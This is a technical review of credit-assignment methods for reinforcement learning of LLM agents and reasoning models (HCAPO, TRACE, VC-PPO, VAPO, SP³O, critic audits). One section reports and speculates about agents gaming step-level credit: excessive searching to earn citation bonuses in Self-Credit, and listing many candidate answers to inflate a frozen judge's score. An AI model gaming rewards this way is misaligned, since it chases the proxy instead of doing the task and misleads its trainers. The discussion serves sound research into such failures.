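A training program can easily go back over an attempt because it keeps the transcript. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that rescores each action after telling the model how the attempt ended.

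The method builds on a ratio from 2019:

ρ = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s).

The denominator is the ordinary probability of the action, and the numerator is its probability among attempts that end in the given outcome. If the outcome is success, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into Q(s, a) / V(s). When the coding agent opened the file with the bug, its chance of success rose from 0.3 to 0.5, so ρ would be 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. An action that left the chance of success unchanged would have a ratio of 1.

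HCAPO approximates this ratio without training another model. It adds the successful final state to the prompt and has the model calculate how probable the tokens it already wrote now are:

π_hind(aₜ) = exp(average log-probability of the tokens in aₜ / temperature).

The model writes nothing new, so this takes only about 8% of training time. HCAPO then divides each score by the average score in the same attempt and limits extreme values:

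ρₜ = clip(π_hind(aₜ) / average π_hind, C_min, C_max).

Multiplying ρₜ by the final reward gives a hindsight value Hᵢ,ₜ for action t in attempt i. With μ and σ_H as the group's mean and standard deviation of these values, the final advantage is

Aᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ + ω × (Hᵢ,ₜ − μ) / σ_H.

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, and ω sets the weight of the second. In successful attempts, HCAPO replaces a negative second term with zero, so hindsight never reduces the credit of their actions.

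Tan and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model. GiGPO compares actions taken from identical situations in different attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| PPO with a critic | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
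| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

HCAPO's gain over GRPO is large, but its lead over GiGPO is within the variation between training runs. HCAPO also shortened WebShop attempts from about 7.8 steps to 5.8.

HCAPO departs from the theory by dividing an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight score instead of by the action's ordinary probability. Suppose an attempt contains two actions: a routine one with probability 0.95 both before and after the model learns the outcome, and an insight whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The true ratios are 1 for the routine action and 4 for the insight. HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score, 0.675, and gets 1.41 and 0.59. Its ratio measures how predictable an action looks in hindsight compared with its neighbours, so it can give an obvious step more credit than a decisive one. Tan and colleagues replace the ordinary probability because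 they consider it intractable, given the vast number of possible actions. But the probability of the exact tokens the model wrote is available, since the policy update uses it.

Even with exact ratios, HCAPO would overstate an action's benefit. The 2019 formula averages over all attempts that pass through a situation, including those that took another action there. HCAPO applies the ratio only to attempts that took the action, which counts its benefit twice. For the agent that opened the right file, the average would be 1.67 × 0.5, or 0.83, instead of 0.5. The ranking of actions within a situation stays the same, but the differences between them grow.

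These flaws make the good results harder to attribute to accurate hindsight. Another method provides better evidence that it matters which actions get extra credit. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the final test into separate checks, such as the right product and a price within budget, and gives extra credit only to actions that the logs connect to a check. This reached 93.7% on ALFWorld and 83.6% on WebShop with the same model. Shuffling the connections while crediting the same number of actions lowered the results to 79.4% and 67.3%, barely above GRPO.

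### TRACE: scoring each tool call by the answer it reveals

If a failure earns 0, HCAPO can't single out the good actions in a failed attempt, because multiplying by the reward gives every action a hindsight value of 0. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) credits these actions by measuring how much each tool call helps to predict the correct answer. Its agents search a collection of documents to answer questions with short, known answers.

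After each tool reply, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far and calculates the average log-probability ℓₖ of the tokens in the correct answer. The agent never sees this calculation. TRACE turns the result into a remaining gap, dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1, and defines the value after k tool calls as

V(Sₖ) = log(d₀ / dₖ).

The credit for the next call is the change in value:

δₖ = V(Sₖ₊₁) − V(Sₖ) = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁).

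This is a TD error with γ = 1 and no reward before the end. A call that halves the gap gets log 2 (about 0.69), whether the gap shrinks from 5 to 2.5 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

For one question, the agent had to find the former name of a software company. It made seven tool calls, which received credits of 1.18, −0.12, −0.19, −0.14, 0.43, 5.44 and 0.02. Most of the credit went to the sixth call, a reworded search that returned a sentence showing that Errplane had become InfluxData. The seventh call, a check, received almost none.

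A search often only lists links, and the answer appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each credit with the next two:

cₖ = (δₖ + 0.8δₖ₊₁ + 0.64δₖ₊₂) / 2.44.

In the example, the fourth call now receives 1.51 instead of −0.14. Its search found nothing useful and is rewarded only because a good search came two calls later. Eligibility traces misassign credit in a similar way.

TRACE also gives calls near the end an extra share of the outcome advantage. It then multiplies the turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to the GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

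The credits can show where a failed attempt went wrong. In one example, the agent had to find how many of three women shared a certain surname. The correct answer was 2, and the transcript supported it by the sixth call. The agent then searched an incomplete page for "Bush", found no match and eventually answered 0. The search received a credit of −4.05. Tao and colleagues think this credit locates the agent's false conclusion, but it was calculated from the tool's reply, before the agent drew any conclusion. Searching for the name was reasonable, and the penalty partly reflects that the frozen model was misled too.

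On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, TRACE raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2% to 35.6%, while GRPO raised it to 30.0%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, TRACE raised accuracy from 8.4% to 42.6%, while GRPO raised it to 36.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the final reward, and turn credit added about 6 points. TRACE also beat GRPO on three tests that used the live web. The detailed comparisons rest on single training runs.

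The method needs an answer that a frozen model can score. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one reference patch would measure progress in coding, where an agent may have to edit several files.

### When added credit leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can help an agent learn, but they can also change its goal. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds rewards without changing the goal. It assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′.

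With γ = 1, the additions telescope, and their total over an attempt is Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_start). Suppose the potential is always 0 once an attempt has ended. The expected total reward J of a policy π then becomes

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s_start)].

The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so every policy's return falls by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. GAE's TD errors have this form, with the critic's prediction as the potential, because the prediction after the last token is 0.

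The one-step credits in TRACE also telescope, summing to log(d₀/d_T), where d_T is the gap after the last tool call. Tao and colleagues point out that redundant calls can't inflate this total. But the total depends on where the attempt ends, so the guarantee does not apply.

Suppose engineers added these credits, at a weight of 0.2, to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. One policy answers correctly 60% of the time and averages a total credit of 2. Another gathers more evidence and averages a total credit of 3, but it often runs out of turns and answers correctly only 50% of the time. The first policy's average reward is 0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0 and the second's is 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, so training would favour the second even though it is correct less often.

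Subtracting V(S_T) at the end of every attempt would fix this, but if each turn then received the sum of all later rewards, turn k would get R − V(Sₖ), and the credits would act only as a baseline. TRACE instead gives each turn only the credits that come soon after it, to steer learning more directly. The shaping guarantee doesn't apply to this method, which is accurate only if V tracks the agent's real chance of success.

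Averaging over three calls also weakens the protection against padding. Suppose one call has a credit of 6 and all others, including several after it, have 0. If the call with a credit of 6 comes first, the averaged credits add up to 2.46. If two useless calls come before it, they receive 1.57 and 1.97, and the total rises to 6. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging gives up the exact telescoping property. They found that attempts grew longer sooner with TRACE than with GRPO, but accuracy rose as well, so this is not evidence of padding.

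HCAPO's extra term is not a difference of potentials either, so it has no such guarantee. Li and colleagues state that their extra term also lacks one. They rely instead on limiting the size of each correction and withholding credit when the evidence is incomplete.

### Models that learn to earn the credit

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case of a model gaming step-level credit. In this method, the agent summarizes its work whenever its context fills up and cites the turns that mattered. If the attempt succeeds, training gives the cited turns extra credit. The agent can therefore influence its own rewards, and the researchers warn that it could cite every turn.

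They therefore compare citations across attempts at the same question. A turn gets more credit if it is cited in several successful attempts and no failed ones. It gets no bonus if it is cited in both kinds, and a larger penalty if it is cited repeatedly but only in failed attempts.

Without this last penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model searched excessively and failed to settle on an answer. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below GRPO's 27.7%. Yin and colleagues think the model was likely over-optimizing for the bonus. The change in behaviour supports this explanation better than the drop in accuracy does, because the model also lost information about which searches lead nowhere, which could itself have lowered accuracy. The study does not show that the agent inflated its citations.

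Gaming TRACE would be harder because the judge is frozen and the correct answer is fixed. But the transcript the judge reads includes the agent's own words. An agent might earn credit by listing many possible answers, since naming the correct one could make it easier for the judge to predict without any new evidence. Tao and colleagues did not observe this, but they did find that giving turn credit too much weight lowered accuracy, which peaked at 35.6% and fell to 31.1% at the highest weight they tried. They attribute the fall to the frozen model's judgement outweighing the final reward.

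## Critics that start wrong or lose the final reward

PPO's critic is another model whose estimates can outweigh the final reward. Unlike the frozen judge in TRACE, the critic keeps learning, but its early mistakes can ruin the policy before the critic has learned much. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance reported such a case in March 2025. They used PPO with its usual settings to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The model's answers soon became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

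The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The program checked only the final answer, so the reward did not favor short reasoning. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and traced the collapse to the critic. Its predictions were wrong from the start, and its training targets carried almost none of the final reward back to early tokens.

### A critic copied from a reward model

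At the time, engineers commonly started the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. Training adjusts a reward model's score only at the token that ends the answer, and an unfinished answer tends to get a low score because it is incomplete. A critic should instead predict the average final reward, which can be high before the language model has written anything.

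Suppose a model answers an easy question in four steps and succeeds 80% of the time, whatever it writes on the way. With rewards of 0 and 1, the true value is 0.8 throughout, and every step has a true advantage of 0. The copied critic's predictions rise from 0.2 to 0.8 as the answer nears completion. Averaged over many attempts, GAE with λ = 0.95 then produces these numbers:

| Step | True value before it | Critic's prediction | TD error | Advantage |
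|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first advantage is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.2, or about 0.57, because each rise in the predictions looks like progress and the first step gets a share of all three.

Yuan and colleagues measured this pattern in their runs, where the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages. They conclude that the model came to favour early tokens and therefore wrote shorter answers. This explanation is incomplete because an undeserved bonus cancels out on average if every token the model could write at that position gets the same bonus. Answers shrink only if ending the answer gets a larger bonus than continuing it.

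GAE can create that difference when answers are long. If the example is stretched to 1,000 tokens and the predictions again rise evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, each TD error is about 0.0006. At λ = 0.95, an early token that continues the answer then gets an advantage of about 0.0006/0.05 = 0.012. If the model could instead end the answer there with a one-token guess that is right 30% of the time, the guess would get the real reward at once, so its average advantage would be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Training would favour the guess, although continuing succeeds 80% of the time. At λ = 1, continuing would get 0.6 and the guess 0.1, so training would favour continuing.

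### Targets that carry almost none of the reward

Training was slow to correct a critic that started wrong, because the default λ of 0.95 also applied to the critic's targets. Near the start of the 1,000-token answer, the final reward has almost no weight in the target, which is the old prediction plus the advantage, 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212. The true value is 0.8, so even a perfect fit to this target closes only 2% of the gap.

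With λ = 1, the targets would average 0.8 at every position. With λ = 0.95, the correction spreads backward from the end over many updates, as it did for the stuck critic. Meanwhile, the policy keeps learning from the wrong advantages.

### Pretraining the critic and using two values of λ

Yuan and colleagues call their remedy value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. Before reinforcement learning begins, they freeze the policy, sample answers from it and train the critic on the final rewards. Because the policy is frozen, the true values do not change, so the critic has a stable target.

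During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the quick phase as learning the right range of values, and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition, was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic. With a pretrained critic, the answers no longer collapsed.

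The other change, decoupled GAE, uses λ = 1 for the critic and a smaller λ for the policy, as described earlier. With outputs limited to about 8,000 tokens, the two changes together raised AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9%. The paper's summary reports a larger increase, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 49.0% comes from a run with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME, 8,000 tokens | AIME, 16,000 tokens |
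|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6% | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% | not reported |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

VC-PPO's lead over GRPO did not extend beyond mathematics. At the longer limit, GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Their results on programming problems were also nearly equal. Most of the training data was mathematical.

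Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while holding the critic's at 1. AIME accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, so some bootstrapping helped the policy. VC-PPO without decoupled GAE also scored 29.4%, and its results on GPQA and a second AIME measure match those of the λ = 1 run. It may therefore have used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, its low score is evidence that λ = 1 hurt the policy, not that bootstrapped targets hurt the critic.

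A second ByteDance paper, from April 2025, has clearer evidence about the targets. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined both remedies with five other changes, one of which adapts the policy's λ to the length of the answer. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model, they reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, with peaks of 60% to 61% in three separate runs. They then removed one change at a time:

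| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |
| Standard PPO | 5% |

Under standard PPO, the model collapsed to answering directly without any reasoning, and the same happened with VAPO when the critic wasn't pretrained. Yue and colleagues attribute the lower score without decoupled GAE to the decay of the reward signal, which is consistent with training the critic on bootstrapped targets. Removing any one of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points.

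These losses can't be read as each change's share of the improvement, because the seven add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points that separate VAPO from standard PPO. Once the critic starts badly enough to make the answers collapse, the other changes can do little.

### When an arbitrary critic adds bias

Decoupled GAE trains the critic with one λ and computes advantages with another. Yuan and colleagues justify this by claiming that the choice of value function never adds bias to the policy gradient. As derived earlier, this is true at λ = 1 but not in general when λ < 1, because a token's advantage then also depends on the critic's predictions at later tokens.

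Suppose the model can write token A or token B, each followed by n more tokens, and both lead to success half the time. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 for every text after A but wrongly predicts 0.1 for every text after B. On average, GAE then gives A an advantage that exceeds B's by

0.4 × (1 − λⁿ).

At λ = 1 the difference is zero. At λ = 0.95 it is 0.02 if one token follows and almost 0.4 if a hundred follow, so training would favour A however many attempts it used. The collapse in answer length is a practical case of the same problem, because the value function was copied from a reward model and overrated short answers.

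*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general upper bound on the bias that comes from the critic. When γ is 1 and an attempt has H steps, the bound contains the factor 1 − λᴴ⁻¹, which is zero at λ = 1 and approaches 1 for long attempts at any fixed λ below 1. The actual bias may be much smaller than the bound, which depends on assumptions that large neural networks may not meet. The analysis also includes errors from PPO's clipping and from reusing old attempts, which remain even at λ = 1.

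Qi and colleagues found that critic errors affected the policy in the small mathematics test described earlier. With a variant of PPO, training was stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99. The critic was predicting values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. When they changed its output layer to keep every prediction within that range, training at 0.99 also became stable.

A wrong critic can still bias training toward short answers at λ = 1 if the training program averages the loss over each answer's length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses PPO with this averaging and argues that λ = 1 may push the model toward shorter answers whether or not they are correct. The proof that a baseline adds no bias does not apply here, because the averaging divides each token's update by the answer's length, which depends on the token the model chose.

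For example, suppose a model can finish in 100 tokens or in 1,000, with an 80% chance of success either way, and the critic always predicts 0.2. Both choices get an average advantage of 0.6. Dividing by length gives 0.006 for the short answer and 0.0006 for the long one, so training favours the short one. An accurate critic would give both an average advantage of 0. VAPO avoids this by giving every token in a batch the same weight.

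Still, λ = 1 need not shorten answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it for both networks and started the critic with a random value head and no pretraining. Answers grew longer and accuracy rose during training, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each policy update averaged over 8,192 answers, which reduces the noise from a poor baseline, and the critic received twelve updates for each policy update. Neither PPO nor an untrained critic therefore inevitably causes the collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw.

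### Making λ depend on the length of the answer

A fixed λ gives early tokens a much larger share of the final reward in short answers than in long ones, so VAPO chooses λ separately for each answer. For an answer of l tokens, it sets the sum of GAE's weights, 1 + λ + λ² + …, to a fixed multiple α of the length:

1/(1 − λ) = αl, which gives λ = 1 − 1/(αl).

The product αl is roughly the number of tokens over which credit fades to 37%. At α = 0.05, this distance is 5% of the answer's length. A 400-token answer then has the usual λ of 0.95, while an 8,000-token answer has 0.9975. The formula only works if αl is greater than 1, so very short answers need a separate rule.

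The observed return has the least weight at the first token, where it is λˡ⁻¹. Wei and colleagues show that this minimum hardly depends on the length. Taking its logarithm gives

(l − 1) × ln(1 − 1/(αl)) ≈ −(l − 1)/(αl) ≈ −1/α.

The first approximation uses ln(1 − x) ≈ −x, which is accurate for small x, and the second treats l − 1 as l. The minimum weight is therefore about e^(−1/α). For a token with a fraction f of the answer remaining, the same steps give a weight of about e^(−f/α).

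| α | λ for 8,000 tokens | Weight halfway through | Weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.99875 | 0.007 | 0.000045 |
| 0.5 | 0.99975 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.99992 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

The approximation is close even for fairly short answers. With 1,000 tokens and α = 0.5, the exact weight is 0.998⁹⁹⁹, which also rounds to 0.14.

VAPO used α = 0.05, so the observed reward had almost no direct effect on the first half of a long answer. The 15 points the paper credits to length-adaptive λ therefore can't have come from carrying the reward all the way back. They more likely came from extending credit in an 8,000-token answer from about 20 tokens back to about 400, which can make up for a critic that responds late to a good or bad step. Early tokens still depended on an accurate critic. At this setting, the factor in Su and colleagues'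 bound is almost 1, compared with 0.49 at α = 1.5.

### What later systems kept

VC-PPO and VAPO date from spring 2025 and were tested mainly on mathematics, with a single starting model. Later systems kept much of their training method. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers and phones through their screens. The agent was trained with critic pretraining, decoupled GAE and length-adaptive λ, with the same α of 0.05 as VAPO.

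Three 2026 methods also train the critic with λ = 1 and adapt the policy's λ to length, but they mostly use a much larger α, which gives the observed reward more influence. Hou and colleagues chose 1.5, Qi and colleagues chose 0.4, and Wei and colleagues compared 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. In Qi and colleagues' small test, training was faster with α = 0.4 than with λ = 1. It was faster still with a fixed λ of 0.99, but accuracy on new problems later fell.

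The best amount of bootstrapping is still uncertain. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that several studies, including VC-PPO, compared λ = 1 only with values so small that the final reward disappeared over long answers. The λ they tested corresponds to an α of about 1.1 at 8,192 tokens, which is far outside the range of λ below 1 that VC-PPO tested.

Researchers agree less about pretraining the critic. Hou and colleagues needed much more pretraining data for their agents, whereas Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warming up the critic in a small test, though they still warmed it up for 15 iterations in larger runs. The 2025 remedies also don't prevent every collapse. When Hou and colleagues ran plain VAPO in a system that trains on attempts from slightly outdated versions of the policy, it collapsed after about 90 steps. They attribute the collapse to VAPO's clipping, which failed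 to block updates from tokens whose probabilities had changed too much since the model wrote them.

*Trust the Critic More* (2026) does the opposite and sets the policy's λ to 0. Every token except the last then gets its advantage entirely from the change in the critic's prediction, so the policy can learn from part of an answer without waiting for the final reward. This works only if the critic's predictions change at the steps that matter.

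## Critics that miss which steps mattered

Researchers can compare changes in a critic's predictions with changes in the policy's real chance of success. In mathematics, the two often disagree.

### Restarting the policy to audit a critic

A language model can resume from any point in an answer because it needs only the text so far to continue. To check a critic, researchers cut an answer off partway, have the policy finish it many times, and compare the share of correct completions with the critic's prediction.

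Audits need many restarts. If the true value is V, the success rate over K restarts has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K). At V = 0.5, this is 0.29 for 3 restarts, 0.11 for 20 and 0.03 for 256. Even 256 restarts before and after a step are too few to reliably detect a change of 0.05 in the chance of success.

The best-known early audit of a critic dates from 2024 and appears in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with PPO and measured the value of each reasoning step by restarting the model from it 256 times. The critic often gave high values to hopeless positions and low values to promising ones. Even late in training, only about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value, and the errors grew toward the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorized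 common openings and could not generalize to the more varied later steps.

They also tested whether the critic could at least rank alternatives. The policy wrote five possible next steps from the same starting point, and the step with the critic's highest prediction was taken as its choice. A random choice finds the best step 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better. Choosing by estimates from a few fresh restarts found the best step far more often, which shows that the task was possible.

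Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore replaced the critic with nine restarts from every step. This made each round of training up to five times slower, but the model still reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

The same critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on the usual measure, explained variance, where 1 is perfect. A critic can score well just by recognizing which problems are hard. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and the critic predicts the problem's success rate at every position. The rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the prediction errors a variance of 0.09, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, even though the critic does not distinguish one step from another.

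### Flat predictions within an answer

Li, Yan and colleagues (September 2026) named this pattern value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and audited 64 of its answers at 19 intermediate positions, restarting generation 128 to 256 times from each position to measure its value. The measured values often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring positions, but the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. During training, the critic got better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each answer.

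*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by an overlapping team, checked only the direction of the changes. The critic got it right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, which is no better than chance. In one answer, the model correctly derived sin² x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The claim lowered the measured chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

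Such errors change how credit is divided within an answer. At λ = 1, the advantages of neighbouring tokens differ by

Âₜ − Âₜ₊₁ = (R − V̂(sₜ)) − (R − V̂(sₜ₊₁)) = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

If the answer fails, an accurate critic gives the start of the false claim an advantage of about −1 and the text after it about 0. The PPO critic penalizes the text after the claim slightly more than the claim itself.

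A completely flat critic is the stuck critic from the earlier maths example. At λ = 1 it adds noise but no bias, and at λ = 0.95 it shifts nearly all the credit to the end of the answer.

In *Hista and Numca* (May 2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues support these findings with a benchmark of about 5,000 intermediate positions from 1,000 mathematics problems. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its attempts, and measured how far different estimates were from the success rate over 20 restarts.

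| Estimate of the value | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 attempts at the problem | 0.164 |
| Critic, on new data | 0.161 |
| Critic, on data it had trained on | 0.152 |
| Numca | 0.136 |

The critic's predictions were close to the group average almost everywhere. To match an average over 40 attempts, the critic must estimate a problem's difficulty. But this average is the same at every position, and a critic should improve on it as the answer progresses.

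With only 20 restarts, even perfect predictions would show an average error of up to about 0.09. This noise does not explain the whole error, because Numca had a lower error against the same reference values. Numca averages the rewards of attempts that have produced the same intermediate numbers so far. On science questions, where such numbers are rare, it did no better than the group average.

### Why the loss does not require flat predictions

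Li and colleagues attribute the flatness partly to the critic's loss. With Monte Carlo targets, every position in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. Let vₜ be the prediction at position t and v̄ the average prediction over the T positions of the answer. Each error can be split into two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R).

Squaring this and averaging over positions produces a cross term, 2(v̄ − R) times the average of vₜ − v̄. That average is zero by the definition of v̄, which leaves

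(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)².

The first term is the squared error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance of the predictions across positions. Li and colleagues call the second term an implicit variance penalty because any variation in the predictions within an answer increases it.

However, flat predictions do not minimize the expected loss. For a fixed text s, averaging over the ways the attempt could end gives

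E[(v − R)² | s] = (v − V(s))² + V(s)(1 − V(s)).

The second term does not depend on the prediction v, so the loss is smallest when v equals the true value V(s), whatever the critic predicts for other states.

In the earlier maths example, the value starts at 0.3. At token 400, it rises to 0.8 in a quarter of the attempts and falls to about 0.13 in the rest. The table compares two critics over many such 1,000-token answers.

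| Critic | Squared error of the average | Variance within the answer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Accurate | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Changing the predictions adds 0.02 to the variance term but lowers the other term by 0.07. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the critic would therefore learn the true values. The flattening must come from the limited data and from how training fits the network.

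A long answer has thousands of positions but only one outcome, and the policy will probably never write the same text again. Until the critic has learned to recognize useful steps, most changes in its predictions are noise, and removing them lowers the loss. Memorization also flattens predictions, because a critic that has memorized a training answer's outcome can bring its loss on that answer to zero by predicting that outcome at every position. Both explanations are inferences, but they fit the observation that the critic got better at separating answers while its predictions within each answer flattened.

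Li and colleagues found that the critic's internal representations and gradients were very similar at neighbouring positions, which share almost all of their text. The gradients became less similar as the distance between positions grew. Training with a loss at every token therefore repeats nearly the same update many times, which tends to move neighbouring predictions together.

The researchers also tested critics in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The true value of every square is known, so the critic's predictions can be checked against it. As the researchers enlarged the grid, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. They kept the training settings the same, so on larger grids the critic had to learn more squares from a similar amount of training. The result shows that flattening also occurs outside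 language tasks, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of too little data.

### Training the critic at three positions

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose SP³O, which applies the critic's loss at only three positions in each answer: 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Answers of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still predicts a value for every token, and the policy update stays the same. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

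| Method | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, loss at every token | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| SP³O | 45.6% | 50.5% |

SP³O outscored PPO by 8 points with the smaller model but only 2 with the larger one. It also had the highest average on six tests outside mathematics. Using four or eight positions worked about as well as three, while using 16 or 64 brought the results close to those of ordinary PPO, although the runs varied considerably. Without the fourth position in long answers, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 44.1%, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%.

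SP³O tracked changes within an answer better than PPO did. Its error was 36% lower than PPO's at 30% of the way through the answer, 11% lower at 60%, and 21% lower at 90%. But SP³O trained at these same positions, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the steps between them.

The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. When Li and colleagues chose the three positions at random, accuracy fell to 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random positions, like fixed ones, restrict the variance penalty to three predictions. They are also rarely close together, since the smallest gap between three random positions averages an eighth of the answer. Neither proposed cause of flattening therefore predicts such a poor result.

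Li and colleagues argue that a flat critic's errors matter even at λ = 1, because they don't cancel completely in a finite batch. PPO also reuses each batch for several updates, and wrong advantages can affect which of those updates PPO's clipping blocks.

Wang and colleagues changed the critic's output instead. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

log [P(token | text so far, success) / P(token | text so far, failure)].

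Their critic therefore outputs a change at each token, adds up all the changes so far, and converts the sum into a probability. Average scores on a set of reasoning tests were higher than with PPO, by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Yet in a controlled comparison that held the policy fixed, the new critic got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. This small improvement alone is unlikely to explain such large gains. The new critic also keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, which had stabilized training in Qi and colleagues' experiments and may have helped here too.

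### Good choices from a weak ranking

A November 2026 experiment found a large benefit from using a critic to choose actions, which is surprising given how poorly critics rank steps. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and a critic with PPO, froze both, and tested them on ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks described earlier. At each step, the policy proposed four actions. The program tried each one in a copy of the environment, and the critic predicted the value of the real next state. The agent then took the action with the highest predicted value.

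| How the agent chose | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One sampled action | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9% |
| An action that finishes the task at once, otherwise majority vote | 59.5% |
| Highest critic value | 70.4% |

The critic raised success by 13.5 points over majority vote. Recognizing a finished task accounted for only 2.6 of these points, so most of the gain came from intermediate steps.

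Gao and colleagues tested the critic's ranking of candidate actions directly by estimating the success rate after each action from three continuations. Among 195 pairs with different estimates, the critic ordered only 57% correctly. In half of the pairs, its two predictions differed by no more than 0.008.

The two results are compatible because the ranking test counts every pair equally, while success depends mainly on a few choices. Suppose a critic gets nine of the ten choices that matter right and orders the other 90 at random. Its overall accuracy would be about 54%. Gao and colleagues' data have this pattern. The critic ordered 53% of pairs correctly when the gap between its predictions was in the lower half, and 71% when the gap was in the top quarter. It also correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

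Three continuations are also too few to show reliably which action is better. If two actions have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and their estimates from three continuations differ, the better action has the higher estimate only 63% of the time. A perfect critic would therefore score 63% on such pairs. The agent also chooses among four actions at up to 40 steps, so small advantages can add up.

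This is consistent with the audits in mathematics, because the critic's task in ALFWorld is easier in one respect. After an action, the environment's reply may show that a drawer contains the missing object. When Gao and colleagues removed newly revealed objects from the replies, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. In a mathematical answer, the critic has to assess each step without outside confirmation. The ALFWorld critic also assigns values to whole turns, of which an attempt has at most 40, and this may reduce the problem of repeated updates from neighbouring tokens.

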